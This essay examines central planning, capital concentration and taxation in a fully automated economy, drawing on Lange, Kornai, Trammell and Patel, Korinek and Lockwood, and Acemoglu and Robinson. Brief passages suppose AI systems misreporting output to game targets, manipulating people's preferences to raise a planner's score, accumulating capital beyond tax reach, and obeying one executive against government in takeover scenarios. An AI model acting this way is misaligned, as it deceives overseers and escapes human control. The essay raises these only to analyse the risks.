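AI and modern hardware ease the computing more than any other part of planning. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange wrote that if he were answering Hayek again he would say "so what's the trouble?" and put the equations on a computer, which would solve them in less than a second. He was too hopeful about the computers of his day. Yuri Maltsev, a former Soviet economist who wrote a foreword to Mises's essay, recalls a colleague's joke that a fully balanced plan for the next year would be ready in 30,000 years. The fastest computers are now well over a million times faster than those of the 1980s, so 30,000 years of computing would take them less than eleven days.

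The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had meanwhile found an answer to Mises's point about steel mills. McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, applies it to an economy in which no human does any work. Each production process k runs at a rate z_k, using up some goods and making others. The amount of good i left for consumers is

x_i = Endow_i + Σ_k z_k (Out_k,i − In_k,i)

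where Endow_i is what nature supplies, and Out_k,i and In_k,i are what process k makes and uses at a rate of one. The planner tries to maximise the value of consumption at the prices people pay. McAllester shows that no small change can improve a plan exactly when it is possible to give every good that only producers use a "shadow price" at which each process in operation breaks even and no idle process would make a profit.

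Suppose electricity is the only scarce input, and a loaf takes one unit and a film takes two. People will pay 3 for another loaf and 4 for another film. A unit of electricity is then worth 3 when used for bread and 2 when used for film, so the planner makes more bread. As bread becomes plentiful and films scarcer, people come to value another loaf at 2.50 and another film at 5. A unit of electricity is now worth 2.50 in either use. This is its shadow price, which the planner has found without anyone trading electricity.

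Mises was therefore wrong that only trade in production goods can put a price on them, at least for a planner who knows every Out and In. Even for this planner, a plan that no small change can improve may be much worse than a very different one, especially where production has economies of scale. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) proves that a formal version of Mises's problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can determine, for every possible economy and objective, whether some allocation achieves the objective. But a planner runs only one economy and can settle for a good plan, and the paper explicitly allows for an omniscient planner.

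*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) simulates economies with 150 industries and scores each system on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet need, inequality and corruption. The planner did better than the markets, with an average loss of 0.10, against 0.31 for a simulated market and 0.27 for a market with added arbitrage and hedging. But Fernández Salguero warns that the design favours the planner. The planner can use information about which industries supply which others, while the simulated firms make no use of it. In a typical run, 41 percent of industries have no firm. The planner's score for violating people's rights is zero by assumption, which leaves out the main political objection to planning.

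### Copying what the manager knows

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI also weakens Hayek's point about local knowledge. Their model has a headquarters and several local managers, as in a chain of cafés. A manager who owns her café puts more effort into learning the neighbourhood's tastes, because she could still use what she learned if she fell out with headquarters. As long as that knowledge stays in her head, she should own the café.

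If AI can record a café manager's knowledge and copy it to headquarters, the advantage may shift to central ownership. With two cafés, central ownership is certain to be better when λ > 1 + 3α. λ is the factor by which joint direction multiplies the return on investment, and α is the share of the return without joint direction that a manager could get on her own. If α is 0.2, joint direction has to raise the return by more than 60 percent to meet this condition.

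Headquarters must also be able to keep track of everything. With N similar cafés, of which it can handle K, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and the same α, if headquarters can handle only ten of them, joint direction has to multiply the return by 12 for central control to pay. The required factor falls to 1.21 if headquarters can handle all 100. AI raises this capacity, K, so it could make central control pay in many more businesses.

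Their evidence comes mainly from retail. In the 1980s, the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart's central managers decided what each store would stock. The market share of the four largest American retailers has risen from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent today.

This evidence does not carry over easily to a whole economy. Walmart buys from suppliers at market prices and sells to customers who can go elsewhere. If it were the only firm in the world, it would have no outside prices to use. Mises made a similar argument in 1920, writing that state-run firms could calculate because they were a "socialistic oasis" in a society that still used markets. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, doubts that a model of firms can be extended to command economies. He points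 out that AI can also move knowledge away from the centre, so that a café owner with a capable AI could do the forecasting and stock control that once required a head office.

Walker, who works on AI for lawyers, objects in *Context Engineering* that recording knowledge takes a lot of work and loses some of it. He describes a young company that accepted risky contracts for three years because it needed the business. An AI system that learned from those contracts would mistake the risky terms for company policy. Only a lawyer who had been there would know that they weren't, and her knowledge would need updating as the business changed.

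Walker's objection is strong while people do the work, but it weakens under full automation, where the lawyer and the foreman are AI systems whose memories a planner could copy. Capable AI would then solve much of the information problem in production. It would do less for consumption, because people would still have to discover what they want. Goldstein and Salib draw a similar distinction. They accept that computers can combine information outside a market but doubt that computers can replace markets in eliciting it. A sensible planner would therefore keep shops, charge real prices and let people spend limited budgets, as Lange and McAllester propose. It would also have to guess which new products to make and accept that many would fail.

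### How politics entered the Soviet plan

Soviet planners had trouble with motivation at every level. They usually raised a factory's target after a good year, so a manager who could make 120 tonnes had reason to report that 100 was his limit. In a polemical foreword, Maltsev writes that an enterprise's planned profit was a percentage of its costs, which gave it a reason to spend more. At 10 percent, a factory that spent 100 could show a profit of 10, and one that spent 200 on the same output could show 20.

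The Hungarian economist János Kornai, who wrote *Economics of Shortage* (1980), identified a deeper problem that he called the soft budget constraint. A firm has a hard budget constraint if it must close when it runs out of money. State firms in socialist countries expected the government to rescue them with subsidies, tax relief, easy credit or more favourable prices, so their managers did not fear losses.

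Suppose a ministry has spent 100 on a steelworks that needs another 50 to finish and will then be worth 70. The 100 is gone either way, so the ministry gains 20 by finishing, even though the state will have spent 150 on something worth 70. The steelworks' manager expects this, so he has good reason to underestimate the cost at the start. The ministry could announce that it will never rescue a project, but he would not believe it. This commitment problem gets worse when the minister has friends at the steelworks or fears unrest in the town around it.

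Soft budgets also undermine Lange's procedure. When steel is short, the board raises the price and waits for factories to order less. But a factory that expects the state to cover its losses has little reason to cut its orders, so the shortage continues. Kornai used this to explain why socialist firms hoarded materials and never seemed to have enough of them.

The board might not dare to raise the price. In June 1962 the Soviet government raised the prices of meat and butter. Workers in the city of Novocherkassk went on strike, and soldiers killed more than twenty people. For most of the next three decades Soviet leaders kept the official price of meat almost unchanged, paid growing subsidies and let people queue. Lange conceded in 1967 that price changes create losers, who may resist. The American blogger Mitchell Langbert goes further, arguing that political and bureaucratic processes were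 too inflexible to allow trial and error.

AI managers would ease part of this problem. An AI system that reliably did what it was told would not hide capacity to get an easier target next year. Its reliability would depend on its training, because a system rewarded for meeting targets might learn to misreport for much the same reason as the Soviet manager. AI would not harden the budget by itself, because the minister could still instruct the planner to keep the steelworks open even if it recommended closing them.

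### Whose wants count

Even a planner with perfect data and machines that carry out its plan exactly needs an objective. Lange left the choice of objective to policy and gave the fastest growth in national income over some period as one example. He thought current prices could not guide long-term investment, because investment changes what people want. For example, he noted that the television industry created the demand for television sets.

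McAllester's planner follows what people buy, which he compares to voting. He recognises that the rich get more votes than the poor and says that equal basic incomes would make prices a better guide to human values. He then sets the question of fairness aside, but the distribution of income makes a large difference to the plan. Suppose one person has 910 to spend and nine others have 10 each. The nine have 9 percent of the votes, and the planner will build yachts for the rich person before it builds clinics for the others. With equal incomes, the nine would have 90 percent of the votes.

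In a fully automated economy where the state owns all the capital, nobody earns wages or dividends, so everyone's budget comes from the government. A plan based on consumer spending therefore reflects the government's decision about who has money to spend. Soviet rulers could favour their own officials even without paying them more, by admitting them to closed shops that stocked goods other people queued for.

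A planner might also change what people want. If it both ran the factories and wrote the advertisements, it could improve its score by persuading people to prefer whatever was cheap to make. McAllester suggests that automated pursuit of his objective may have "alignment vulnerabilities" but does not work out any examples. Kulveit compares humans among advanced AIs to a five-year-old among adults, which suggests that such persuasion could be a serious problem.

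### Replacing the planner

Citizens who objected to the plan would need a way to change the planner's instructions or replace it. Elections usually serve this purpose, but they work only if someone can enforce the result against the wishes of whoever controls the planner. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig write that the political danger of centralisation depends less on centralisation itself than on how power is made accountable. They also note that large AI systems increasingly shape what people read and hear, so voters might have to judge the planner by information it had selected.

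Leon Trotsky, writing in exile in the 1930s, argued that where the state is the only employer, the old rule that those who do not work shall not eat is replaced by "who does not obey shall not eat". Soviet rulers still needed miners to dig coal and soldiers to keep order, which gave the population some power over them. With full automation, the state would be everyone's only supplier and would need almost nothing in return, so it could ruin an opponent by cutting her budget to zero.

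A government that planned the whole economy with capable AI might pass the first part of the compatibility test, because it could probably compute and carry out a plan. It would have more trouble with the second part, because the people who controlled the planner would want to keep it but would have little reason to keep an objective that served everyone else. A constitution could fix equal budgets by law, give a court the power to order changes, and have separate computers check the planner's figures. But the judges, the computers and the officers who enforced the court's orders would all depend on the plan for electricity and supplies. To restrain the planner reliably, they would need some resources that it could not cut off.

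### The perfect planner and the efficient market

Goldstein and Salib argue that an AI planner would have no advantage over markets even if it solved the information problem. They use the first welfare theorem to argue that a planner could not improve on a market without failures, at least in allocating existing resources, so the important question is whether markets fail. The possible market failures they discuss are monopoly, harm to people outside a transaction, the cost of making deals, and investors' neglect of a future they do not expect to live to see.

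The condition that markets do not fail matters a great deal, because a perfect planner could improve on markets that do. The high fixed cost of training AI is already one reason to expect a market failure, in the form of firms that can set their own prices. Goldstein and Salib answer that democratic governments can correct such failures with regulation, taxes and competition law. They may well be right, but the comparison is then between a government that corrects a market and a government that runs a plan. Even without market failures, their argument shows only that a planner cannot do better than a market. McAllester's theorem describes an ideal plan that uses the same prices as a market, so the two could be equally efficient.

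In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel think that pooling capital would be more efficient. They expect investment to have economies of scale under full automation, partly because large investors can spread the cost of expert advice. Suppose research costs 1 million and raises annual returns by two percentage points. A fund of 10 million would gain only 200,000, less than the research costs, while a fund of 10 billion would gain 200 million. In a passage added in January 2026, they write that anyone who cared only about efficiency should centralise all capital ownership. They add that if keeping power widely distributed were not a concern, society "might as well go fully communist", with the state owning all capital and sharing the proceeds equally.

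Trammell and Patel care about who holds power, so they do not recommend this and instead propose heavy taxes on capital. They also distinguish state ownership from central planning. A state that owned everything could let AI entrepreneurs compete, each following the prices and local facts relevant to its own venture. This would address much of Hayek's objection and let rival AI managers test new products. But the state would still own every venture and decide who received the income, so this arrangement would do little to reduce the concentration of power.

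Nobody has measured how much output pooling would add, or how likely the people in charge would be to keep it for themselves. Suppose pooling would raise a citizen's income by a fifth, but the rulers might later take everything she had. She would gain on average only if the chance of that were below one in six. This assumes that she would still have an income under private ownership.

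## Private owners of capital in a fully automated economy

The case for taxing capital heavily starts from a forecast of what would happen without the tax. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns on it. In his view, only a shock such as a war or a spendthrift heir reduces it. In December 2025, Trammell and Patel argued that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about an economy where machines do all the work. They expect almost everything to end up with whoever was richest when full automation arrived, or with their heirs.

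In their forecast, they assume that the state will protect enormous private fortunes for generations and take little from them, but their remedy depends on the state taking a great deal.

### Hammers and hands

A carpenter gets little from a third hammer, because he has only two hands. If rich people keep buying hammers, each new one earns less, while firms compete for carpenters to use them and wages rise. Here, capital and labour are complements if accumulating capital lowers capital's share of income, and substitutes if it raises that share.

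The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily firms substitute capital for labour when their relative costs change. In an example from Albrecht (2026), *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20 percent more equipment per worker, so σ is 2. When σ is constant, the ratio of capital income to labour income is proportional to (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ), where K/L is the amount of capital per worker. As capital per worker grows, capital's share of income therefore falls if σ is below 1 and rises if σ is above 1. For example, if capital starts with 40 percent of national income and capital per worker doubles, capital's share falls to 25 percent when σ is 0.5 and rises to about 49 percent when σ is 2.

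| σ | Capital's share after the doubling | Does the extra capital raise wages? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 percent | Yes |
| 1 | 40 percent | Yes |
| 2 | 49 percent | Yes |
| Infinite | 57 percent | No |

In the last row, a machine can replace a worker at a fixed rate in every job, so an extra machine does not make workers more productive.

The evidence suggests that past economies belong in the top row or close to it. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. Among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Piketty's evidence for the opposite view came from Britain and France in the middle of the twentieth century, when capital was scarce and its share of income fell instead of rising. But both governments regulated capital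 unusually heavily in those years, which could explain the fall.

If robots could use tools and build more robots, capital could grow without running out of workers to operate it, and its share of income would rise towards 100 percent.

### From 0.42 to 0.95

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth, or owe more than they own. If every American's wealth were held as shares in one fund that owned all the world's capital, the income coefficient would rise to about 0.75 as wages disappeared.

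Trammell and Patel expect inequality to go higher, because the capital poorer people own is less likely to gain from automation. Houses make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and a modest house contributes nothing to making robots or computers. The land under it is not worth much either, since the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Company shares are more likely to gain, but the richest tenth of households own 93 percent of the public company shares held by American households, and the bottom half own 1 percent. The Gini coefficient for these holdings is probably well over 0.9.

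As an illustration, Trammell and Patel suppose that income inequality settles at a Gini coefficient of 0.95. A society would reach that figure if one person in twenty received all the income, split equally among them. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Inequality would settle at a fixed level only if everyone paid the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of income, earned the same return and suffered no shocks to their wealth.

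If returns differ, the gap between fortunes keeps growing. Suppose two families reinvest everything, one at 10 percent a year and the other, with access to better investments, at 12 percent. The second family's fortune grows six times as much as the first's over a century, and almost 37 times as much over two centuries. Today, founders of new companies regularly overtake old money, but that would stop once the entrepreneurs were machines that investors already owned. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, importing equipment for workers who had too little of it.

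Albrecht accepts that capital's share may rise a long way but doubts that it would reach 100 percent. That would require either perfect substitution in every task or capital that grows without limit relative to labour. Capital grows without limit only if the next machine always earns more than enough to cover its loss of value and the return savers require. Suppose savers want 3 percent a year, and AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year because better hardware replaces it. Every new machine would then have to earn more than 33 percent a year, however many there already were. The rapid progress that makes machines better at replacing people also makes last year's machines obsolete, which raises the return a new machine must earn.

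This objection is a good one against forecasts about the next few decades, but it is weaker under full automation, where no important output needs people. Even if capital's share of income stopped at 80 percent, inequality could be extreme. If the remaining 20 percent were divided equally as wages, and capital income were as unequal as American shareholdings, the Gini coefficient would be about 0.72.

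### Who can buy the fastest-growing companies

The forecast depends partly on the claim that ordinary savers cannot make the best investments. Private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent today. Trammell and Patel attribute the rise to intangible assets such as unpublished technology, which outsiders find hard to value and a company cannot describe publicly without helping its rivals. They note that the sultan of Oman could invest directly in the AI company xAI, while an American with an ordinary retirement account could not.

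Anthropic's stock listing in November 2026 counts against the strongest version of this claim. The company raised a record $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (CNA, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). It set aside up to 20 percent of the shares on offer for retail investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026). Index funds and workplace pension accounts could soon give many more Americans a stake (Revell, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, 2026).

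However, $81 billion is only about 5 percent of $1.5 trillion, so retail investors could buy roughly 1 percent of the company in the offering. Others had already received much of the growth. *Fortune* reported that one early backer, Sound Ventures, had turned $435 million into a stake worth $7 billion, a sixteenfold gain. *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody’s bragging about* (Tully, 2026) estimates that even the first-day jump in the share price was worth about $20 billion to those who had received shares at the offer price.

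The listing also fits Trammell and Patel's view that companies go public to reach a larger pool of money. They expect fewer listings once a handful of people own nearly everything and everyone else's savings are too small to justify the paperwork. American households still have substantial savings, so a listing in 2026 cannot test that prediction.

### Moving only the new investment

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates on larger fortunes. The rates have to rise with wealth because a flat tax would take the same fraction from both families in the example above, and the gap between them would keep growing. A government could prevent this by taking about 1.8 percent of the richer family's wealth each year and nothing from the other's, which would lower the richer family's growth from 12 percent to 10 percent.

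A single country would find this hard, because the owners could invest elsewhere without moving their existing factories. Suppose an investor has 100 in each of two countries, and one of them raises its tax. She leaves her existing capital where it is but reinvests all her returns in the other country. At 5 percent interest, she earns 10 in the first year, so she has 100 in the high-tax country and 110 in the low-tax one. Her capital in the low-tax country reaches double her capital in the high-tax one after a little over eight years, though Trammell and Patel put it at around a decade. At 100 percent interest, which they consider possible under full automation, she earns 200 in the first year, so she already has 300 in the low-tax country and 100 in the high-tax one.

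Depreciation speeds up this shift. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that the graphics chips used for AI lose 30 percent of their value each year. Suppose the investor starts with 100 in each country, her capital wears out at that rate, and she replaces it only in the low-tax country. After one year, she has 70 in the high-tax country. Even if she earns only 5 percent after depreciation, her total is 210, so she has 140 in the low-tax country, twice as much, although no machines have been moved.

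Full automation would also let owners locate their capital in more places, because factories would no longer need to be near skilled workers. A robot factory could operate in an empty desert, in international waters or eventually in space. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) concludes that capital taxes would in many cases need international cooperation.

Governments can sometimes force a tax haven to cooperate. In 2010 the United States threatened to put a 30 percent tax on US payments to foreign banks that did not report their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. The threat worked because Switzerland needed the American economy far more than the United States needed Switzerland's. Suppose instead that a haven started with 1 percent of the world's capital and doubled it every year, while capital elsewhere grew by 5 percent a year.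 The haven would have half of the total after about seven years. Every other government would have a reason to act early, but each would also be tempted to become the haven itself.

Albrecht points out that even if states cooperated perfectly, savers could still respond to a tax on investment returns by spending their money instead of investing it. Suppose savers insist on a 4 percent return after tax, and the government takes half of the return. Machines must then earn 8 percent before tax, so firms install fewer machines, workers have less equipment, and wages fall. In the long run of this model, wages fall by more than the tax raises, so workers would be worse off even if the government gave them all the revenue.

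That argument depends on there being wages to cut. In a fully automated economy where output is proportional to capital, a machine earns the same return however many others there are. Owners can no longer pass the tax on to workers by investing less, so they bear it themselves. The tax slows growth, which Trammell and Patel acknowledge would be a bigger problem than it is now, because growth would depend directly on how much people saved. A heavy capital tax could therefore harm the people it was meant to help if a government introduced it while most of them still lived on wages.

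### What else a government could tax

Taxes on wages would not be an option for long. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a labour tax can raise as a fraction of output:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how much people cut their hours when the tax rises. When ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46 percent of output if labour receives 60 percent of income, 9.5 percent if it receives 10 percent, and 1 percent if it receives 1 percent. The alternatives differ in how easily owners can avoid them and how they affect the concentration of wealth.

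| Tax on | Main ways to avoid it | Effect on who owns capital |
|---|---|---|
| Capital, at rising rates | Invest elsewhere or save less | Can stop the largest fortunes from pulling away |
| Consumption | Delay spending or hide it | Small while owners keep reinvesting |
| Inheritance | Live longer | Breaks up fortunes only when owners die |
| Natural resources | Few | Small, because the tax base is small |
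| AI use by consumers | Run a model privately | Small, because business use is exempt |

Korinek and Lockwood favour a consumption tax while people do most of the consuming, because it does not penalise saving. Suppose a person has $100 and can earn 10 percent by waiting a year. A consumption tax of 25 percent on top of the price lets her buy goods worth $80 now or $88 next year, so waiting still brings her 10 percent more. A tax of 50 percent on investment income would let her buy goods worth $100 now or $105 next year, which halves her reward for waiting. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent could replace all current American taxes.

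Such a tax can also redistribute a great deal. A consumption tax at rate τ takes the same amount as a one-time levy of τ/(1 + τ) on everything a person will ever spend, so a rate of 100 percent takes half. Korinek and Lockwood show that in an economy without labour, a very high rate, with the revenue shared equally, would bring everyone close to the same level of consumption. They recognise that evasion and black markets would limit the rate long before it got that high. Once a government reaches that limit, some tax on capital becomes worthwhile even though it slows growth.

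Trammell and Patel prefer to tax capital anyway, because owners pay no consumption tax on a fortune until they spend it. An owner who lived modestly and reinvested the rest would keep gaining control over factories, data centres and perhaps elections. She could also postpone her spending if she expected a future government to lower the rate. The better tax therefore depends partly on whether the aim is to equalise living standards or power. The economist Tom Holden argues that only differences in consumption matter, which makes the consumption tax the natural choice. His argument is much weaker if wealth can buy political influence.

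A consumption tax also fails if AI systems own the capital and spend it on their own goals. For that case, Korinek and Lockwood propose "harvesting" part of the capital. In their simplest model, the best annual tax is 1 − β, where β is the value people place on consumption next year relative to this year. A common estimate of β is 0.96, which gives a tax of 4 percent. If the AI systems' capital would otherwise grow from 100 to 120 in a year, this tax would give people 4.8 and leave 115.2. A 20 percent tax would give people 24 in the first year but leave only 96, and the capital would shrink every year. The math is sound, but the model doesn't explain why AI systems that own the entire economy would pay the tax.

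Inheritance taxes may discourage saving less than other taxes on capital. Trammell and Patel cite evidence that around half of what people leave behind is money they had kept in case they lived longer. They would tax large inheritances and top up small ones, perhaps with a grant to every newborn. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, objects that medicine in a fully automated economy would probably have cured ageing, so the richest people might never leave an inheritance to tax.

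An advantage of taxing land is that its owner cannot move it abroad and the tax does not reduce the amount of it. But a tax on a natural resource cannot raise more than the resource earns, and natural resources account for only about 5 percent of world income. If an acre rents for $1,000 a year and the tax is $1,100, nobody will want to own it. Korinek and Lockwood would also tax other things that nobody can reproduce, such as radio spectrum, satellite orbits and certain datasets, as well as monopoly profits, which could become large if a few companies dominate AI. Tax officials would still have to separate monopoly profit from the reward for a risky investment that succeeded.

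A more recent idea is to tax AI by the token, the small unit of text that companies use to bill for language models. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a percentage charge on the bill, paid in the country where the customer is. A company could not escape the tax by moving its data centre, and countries without AI companies would also receive revenue. Cloud providers would check the token counts against their own records. If that failed, officials would charge a standard amount for each type of model, and as a last resort they would inspect the model's inner workings. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that only the last method would work at present, and that a firm running its own copy of a model might escape all three. They also note that the United States threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services.

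The token tax exempts business use to avoid discouraging investment, which is sensible but excludes most of a fully automated economy. The tax would apply to a chatbot that plans someone's holiday but not to the AI running a robot factory. It could raise useful revenue during the transition, but it would hardly slow the growth of a fortune that its owner reinvests.

Governments could instead tax robots and computers. Korinek and Lockwood regard this as a capital tax that discourages useful investment, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that critics consider robot taxes hard to define and administer. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once office workers consider moving into manual jobs. That reason would disappear once robots took over the manual jobs too.

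### Four political assumptions

Mowshowitz accepts that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's premises, which he calls "basic math". His complaint is that they leave the most doubtful premises unstated. Four of these are political:

- Courts and police honour every property claim, however large, for generations.
- The owners of capital remain human.
- A state exists that can make those owners pay tax.
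- States cooperate, so that capital has nowhere to escape to.

The forecast needs only secure claims and human owners. The remedy needs all four.

Kulveit doubts that the owners would remain human. In a reply to the essay, he argues that rapid change creates new kinds of capital that no index fund yet includes, and that AI systems would recognise them before people did. Suppose AI systems own 1 percent of all capital and reinvest all their income, so their holdings grow by 20 percent a year. People own the other 99 percent but live off part of the income, so their holdings grow by 15 percent. After 108 years, the AI systems would own half of all capital without having stolen any.

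A law against AI ownership would formally prevent this. Mowshowitz thinks such a law would also make it very difficult for AI systems to do business, but that they would end up with all the capital if the law let them own property. As a middle course, AI systems could manage property in trust for people, as lawyers and fund managers do now. People would keep legal title, but the arrangement works only if they can tell when a manager far more capable than they are is cheating them.

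Critics attack the assumption that owners' claims to capital will stay secure more fiercely than any other. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compared a human title deed in a world of superhuman AI to a crayon note reading "I OWN YOU" that someone waves at the sea. Kulveit mocks faith in such claims as a second stage of denial. People first tell themselves that their labour will always be valuable and, when that fails, that their shares in AI companies will always be valuable.

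### Who will own the galaxies

Simon Lermen's *On Owning Galaxies* (January 2026) responds to the idea that today's shares in AI companies might one day entitle their holders to moons or whole galaxies. He argues that property has always depended on somebody's capacity for violence, and that AI would replace whoever has that capacity now. The Aztecs were rich, but the Spanish had better weapons and took their gold. If a chief executive had an AI that obeyed only him and was powerful enough to resist any government, a dismissal letter from the board would have no effect.

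Lermen also considers gentler outcomes. Several AI systems might respect one another's property to avoid the losses of fighting, but they would not need to respect human property too. An AI might obey every law and still persuade people to sign their property away. An AI that cared about humanity would have little reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that happened to exist when it took over.

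Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, replied that continuity is one possibility worth considering. He agrees that nobody keeps anything if AI turns against people. But he thinks AI that does what its makers intend would probably follow published instructions, much as a good remote employee would. Under those instructions, it would serve its users, obey national law and defer to a corporate board, to which the government would eventually add members. Anyone who wanted to replace the instructions with "obey the chief executive" would have to get past engineers, shareholders and officials. Alexander compares such a person to a hospital director who wants his staff to poison the patients he dislikes. In his scenario, money keeps its value partly because the people in charge are rich, and partly because nobody has time to organise a revolution during the transition.

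Other readers disagreed. One pointed out that Stalin took control of the Soviet Union largely by appointing loyal people to key posts. Alexander answered that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had not even managed to stop his safety researchers from leaving and founding competitors. Another reader asked whether a whole company might turn on everyone outside it. The hospital comparison does not address this possibility, which would not require one man to deceive his colleagues.

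Alexander's argument gives more reason to think that money would survive than that any particular person would keep their fortune. A committee of officials and executives that controlled the most capable AI might keep banks and stock markets running because its members had grown rich through them, but it could still dilute everyone else's shares. Small shareholders would have no more control over the AI than they now have over a company's engineers, and their dividends would depend on the committee's goodwill.

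In an earlier essay, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander wondered whether anyone was asking the government to check whose orders an AI is instructed to put first, its parent company's or the government's. That ranking also determines whether the government can enforce a capital tax. If AI systems run and guard the factories, and they obey the company over the government, a tax office can collect only what the company agrees to pay.

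Trammell and Patel had presented their forecast as conditional from the start, writing that they wanted to explore "what follows if we accept" Piketty's model in a world of growth driven by capital. Patel later said that readers had misunderstood him. According to Mowshowitz, Patel thinks it would be hard to justify a world in which the heirs of Google co-founder Larry Page owned galaxies, even if everyone else had $10 million a year. Mowshowitz would gladly accept such a world if its politics were stable, although he shares the fear that great wealth turns into power.

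The condition is a fair defence of the forecast, because a critic who thinks that AI systems will own everything is rejecting a premise and has not found an error in the reasoning. It is a weaker defence of the recommendation to tax capital, which is useful only if some government will be able to do so.

### Safe from the tax collector

For fortunes to compound over centuries, the annual risk of losing them must be tiny. If the chance of confiscation is 1 percent a year, a fortune has a 37 percent chance of surviving one century and a 13 percent chance of surviving two. For an even chance of lasting 200 years, the annual risk must be below 0.35 percent. Yet the proposed remedy requires a state that can find every large fortune, value it and take part of it each year against the owner's wishes, and a state with that power could also take the rest.

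Hemel (2024), in *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History*, traces the problem to two results. Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 that, under standard assumptions, a government setting taxes before anyone has saved should promise not to tax capital, so that people will save. Stanley Fischer showed in 1980 that once people have saved, the same well-meaning government would want to take all the capital and redistribute it. Savers who foresee this will not believe the promise, which is the same commitment problem as with a surprise levy on capital.

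Japan imposed a one-time levy in 1946 and 1947, with a top rate of 90 percent, but it had just lost a war, and few people would have seen the levy as ordinary policy. In 1999, Donald Trump, then a businessman, proposed a one-time tax of 14.25 percent on the richest Americans to pay off the national debt, but it was never enacted. A constitution could forbid confiscation, but later judges could reinterpret the clause and a later government could ignore it.

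Hemel observes that a capable tax office makes this fear worse, because the government already has the tools to seize wealth. Dismantling the office would reassure owners, but in a fully automated economy it would also leave people without capital dependent on charity. The conflict is milder if the government only wants to keep everyone comfortable. If output grew a hundredfold, 1 percent of it would equal everything the economy produces today, and owners might hardly notice the loss. Preventing the largest fortunes from growing faster than the rest requires a much larger tax, because it has to offset all of their extra growth every year.

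Low taxes do not guarantee security either. Hemel argues that they can let inequality widen until voters demand a much larger seizure, so a rich family might be safer paying 2 percent every year than paying nothing. But the family has this reason to pay only while other people can still take its fortune, and it could keep the 2 percent if it also owned the robots that guarded its property.

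## Democracy as a bargain between rich and poor

A rich family has reason to pay a tax if refusing could cost it the whole fortune. Economists have used similar reasoning to explain why ruling elites gave up their monopoly on power. The British Parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from 8 percent of national product in 1867 to almost 19 percent in 1927. Members of Parliament had expected higher taxes. Lord Elcho, an opponent of the 1867 reform, complained at the time that democracy meant "enabling the poor to tax the rich".

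In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that the elite extended the vote because they feared a revolution. If so, whether democracy lasts in an automated economy may depend on whether the poor can still threaten the rich.

### A threat that comes and goes

Their model has a rich elite, which rules at the start, and a poor majority. Each year has four steps:

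1. Everyone learns whether the poor could revolt this year. Usually they are too disorganised, but a war or a depression can change that.
2. The elite decide whether to give everyone the vote. If they don't, they set a tax, which pays for an equal grant to every person.
3. The poor decide whether to revolt. A revolt always succeeds and the elite lose everything, but the fighting permanently destroys part of the economy.
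4. If the poor have the vote and have not revolted, they set the tax.

The elite set the tax at zero in a quiet year. In a dangerous year they would like to buy peace with a grant, but the poor know the grant will stop when the danger passes. Giving the poor the vote solves this commitment problem because they can then set the tax in quiet years too.

Suppose total income is 100 a year, of which the rich receive 60 and the poor 40. A revolt would destroy half the economy and leave the poor with 50. If the poor could vote, they would choose a tax that moved 20 a year from the rich to them.

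| What the poor get | Average yearly income |
|---|---|
| No transfers | 40 |
| Transfers in dangerous years only, one year in 25 | 42 |
| Revolt | 50 |
| Transfers in dangerous years only, four years in five | 56 |
| The vote | 60 |

These averages start from a dangerous year and count money next year at 95 percent of money now. The formula for the rows with occasional transfers is

(1 − h) + (1 − β(1 − f)) g

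where h is the rich's share of income, g is the transfer, f is the chance that any later year is dangerous, and β is the value of next year's money relative to this year's. When f is 0.04, the most that the elite can credibly offer is worth 42. The poor would rather revolt and get 50, so the elite give them the vote and keep 40 instead of losing everything.

When f is 0.8, the elite can keep power by transferring only about 12 in each dangerous year. This makes revolt unattractive, and the poor believe the offer because the danger will probably return the next year. A well-organised working class is therefore less likely to win the vote in this model. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state in the nineteenth century while an oligarchy kept governing.

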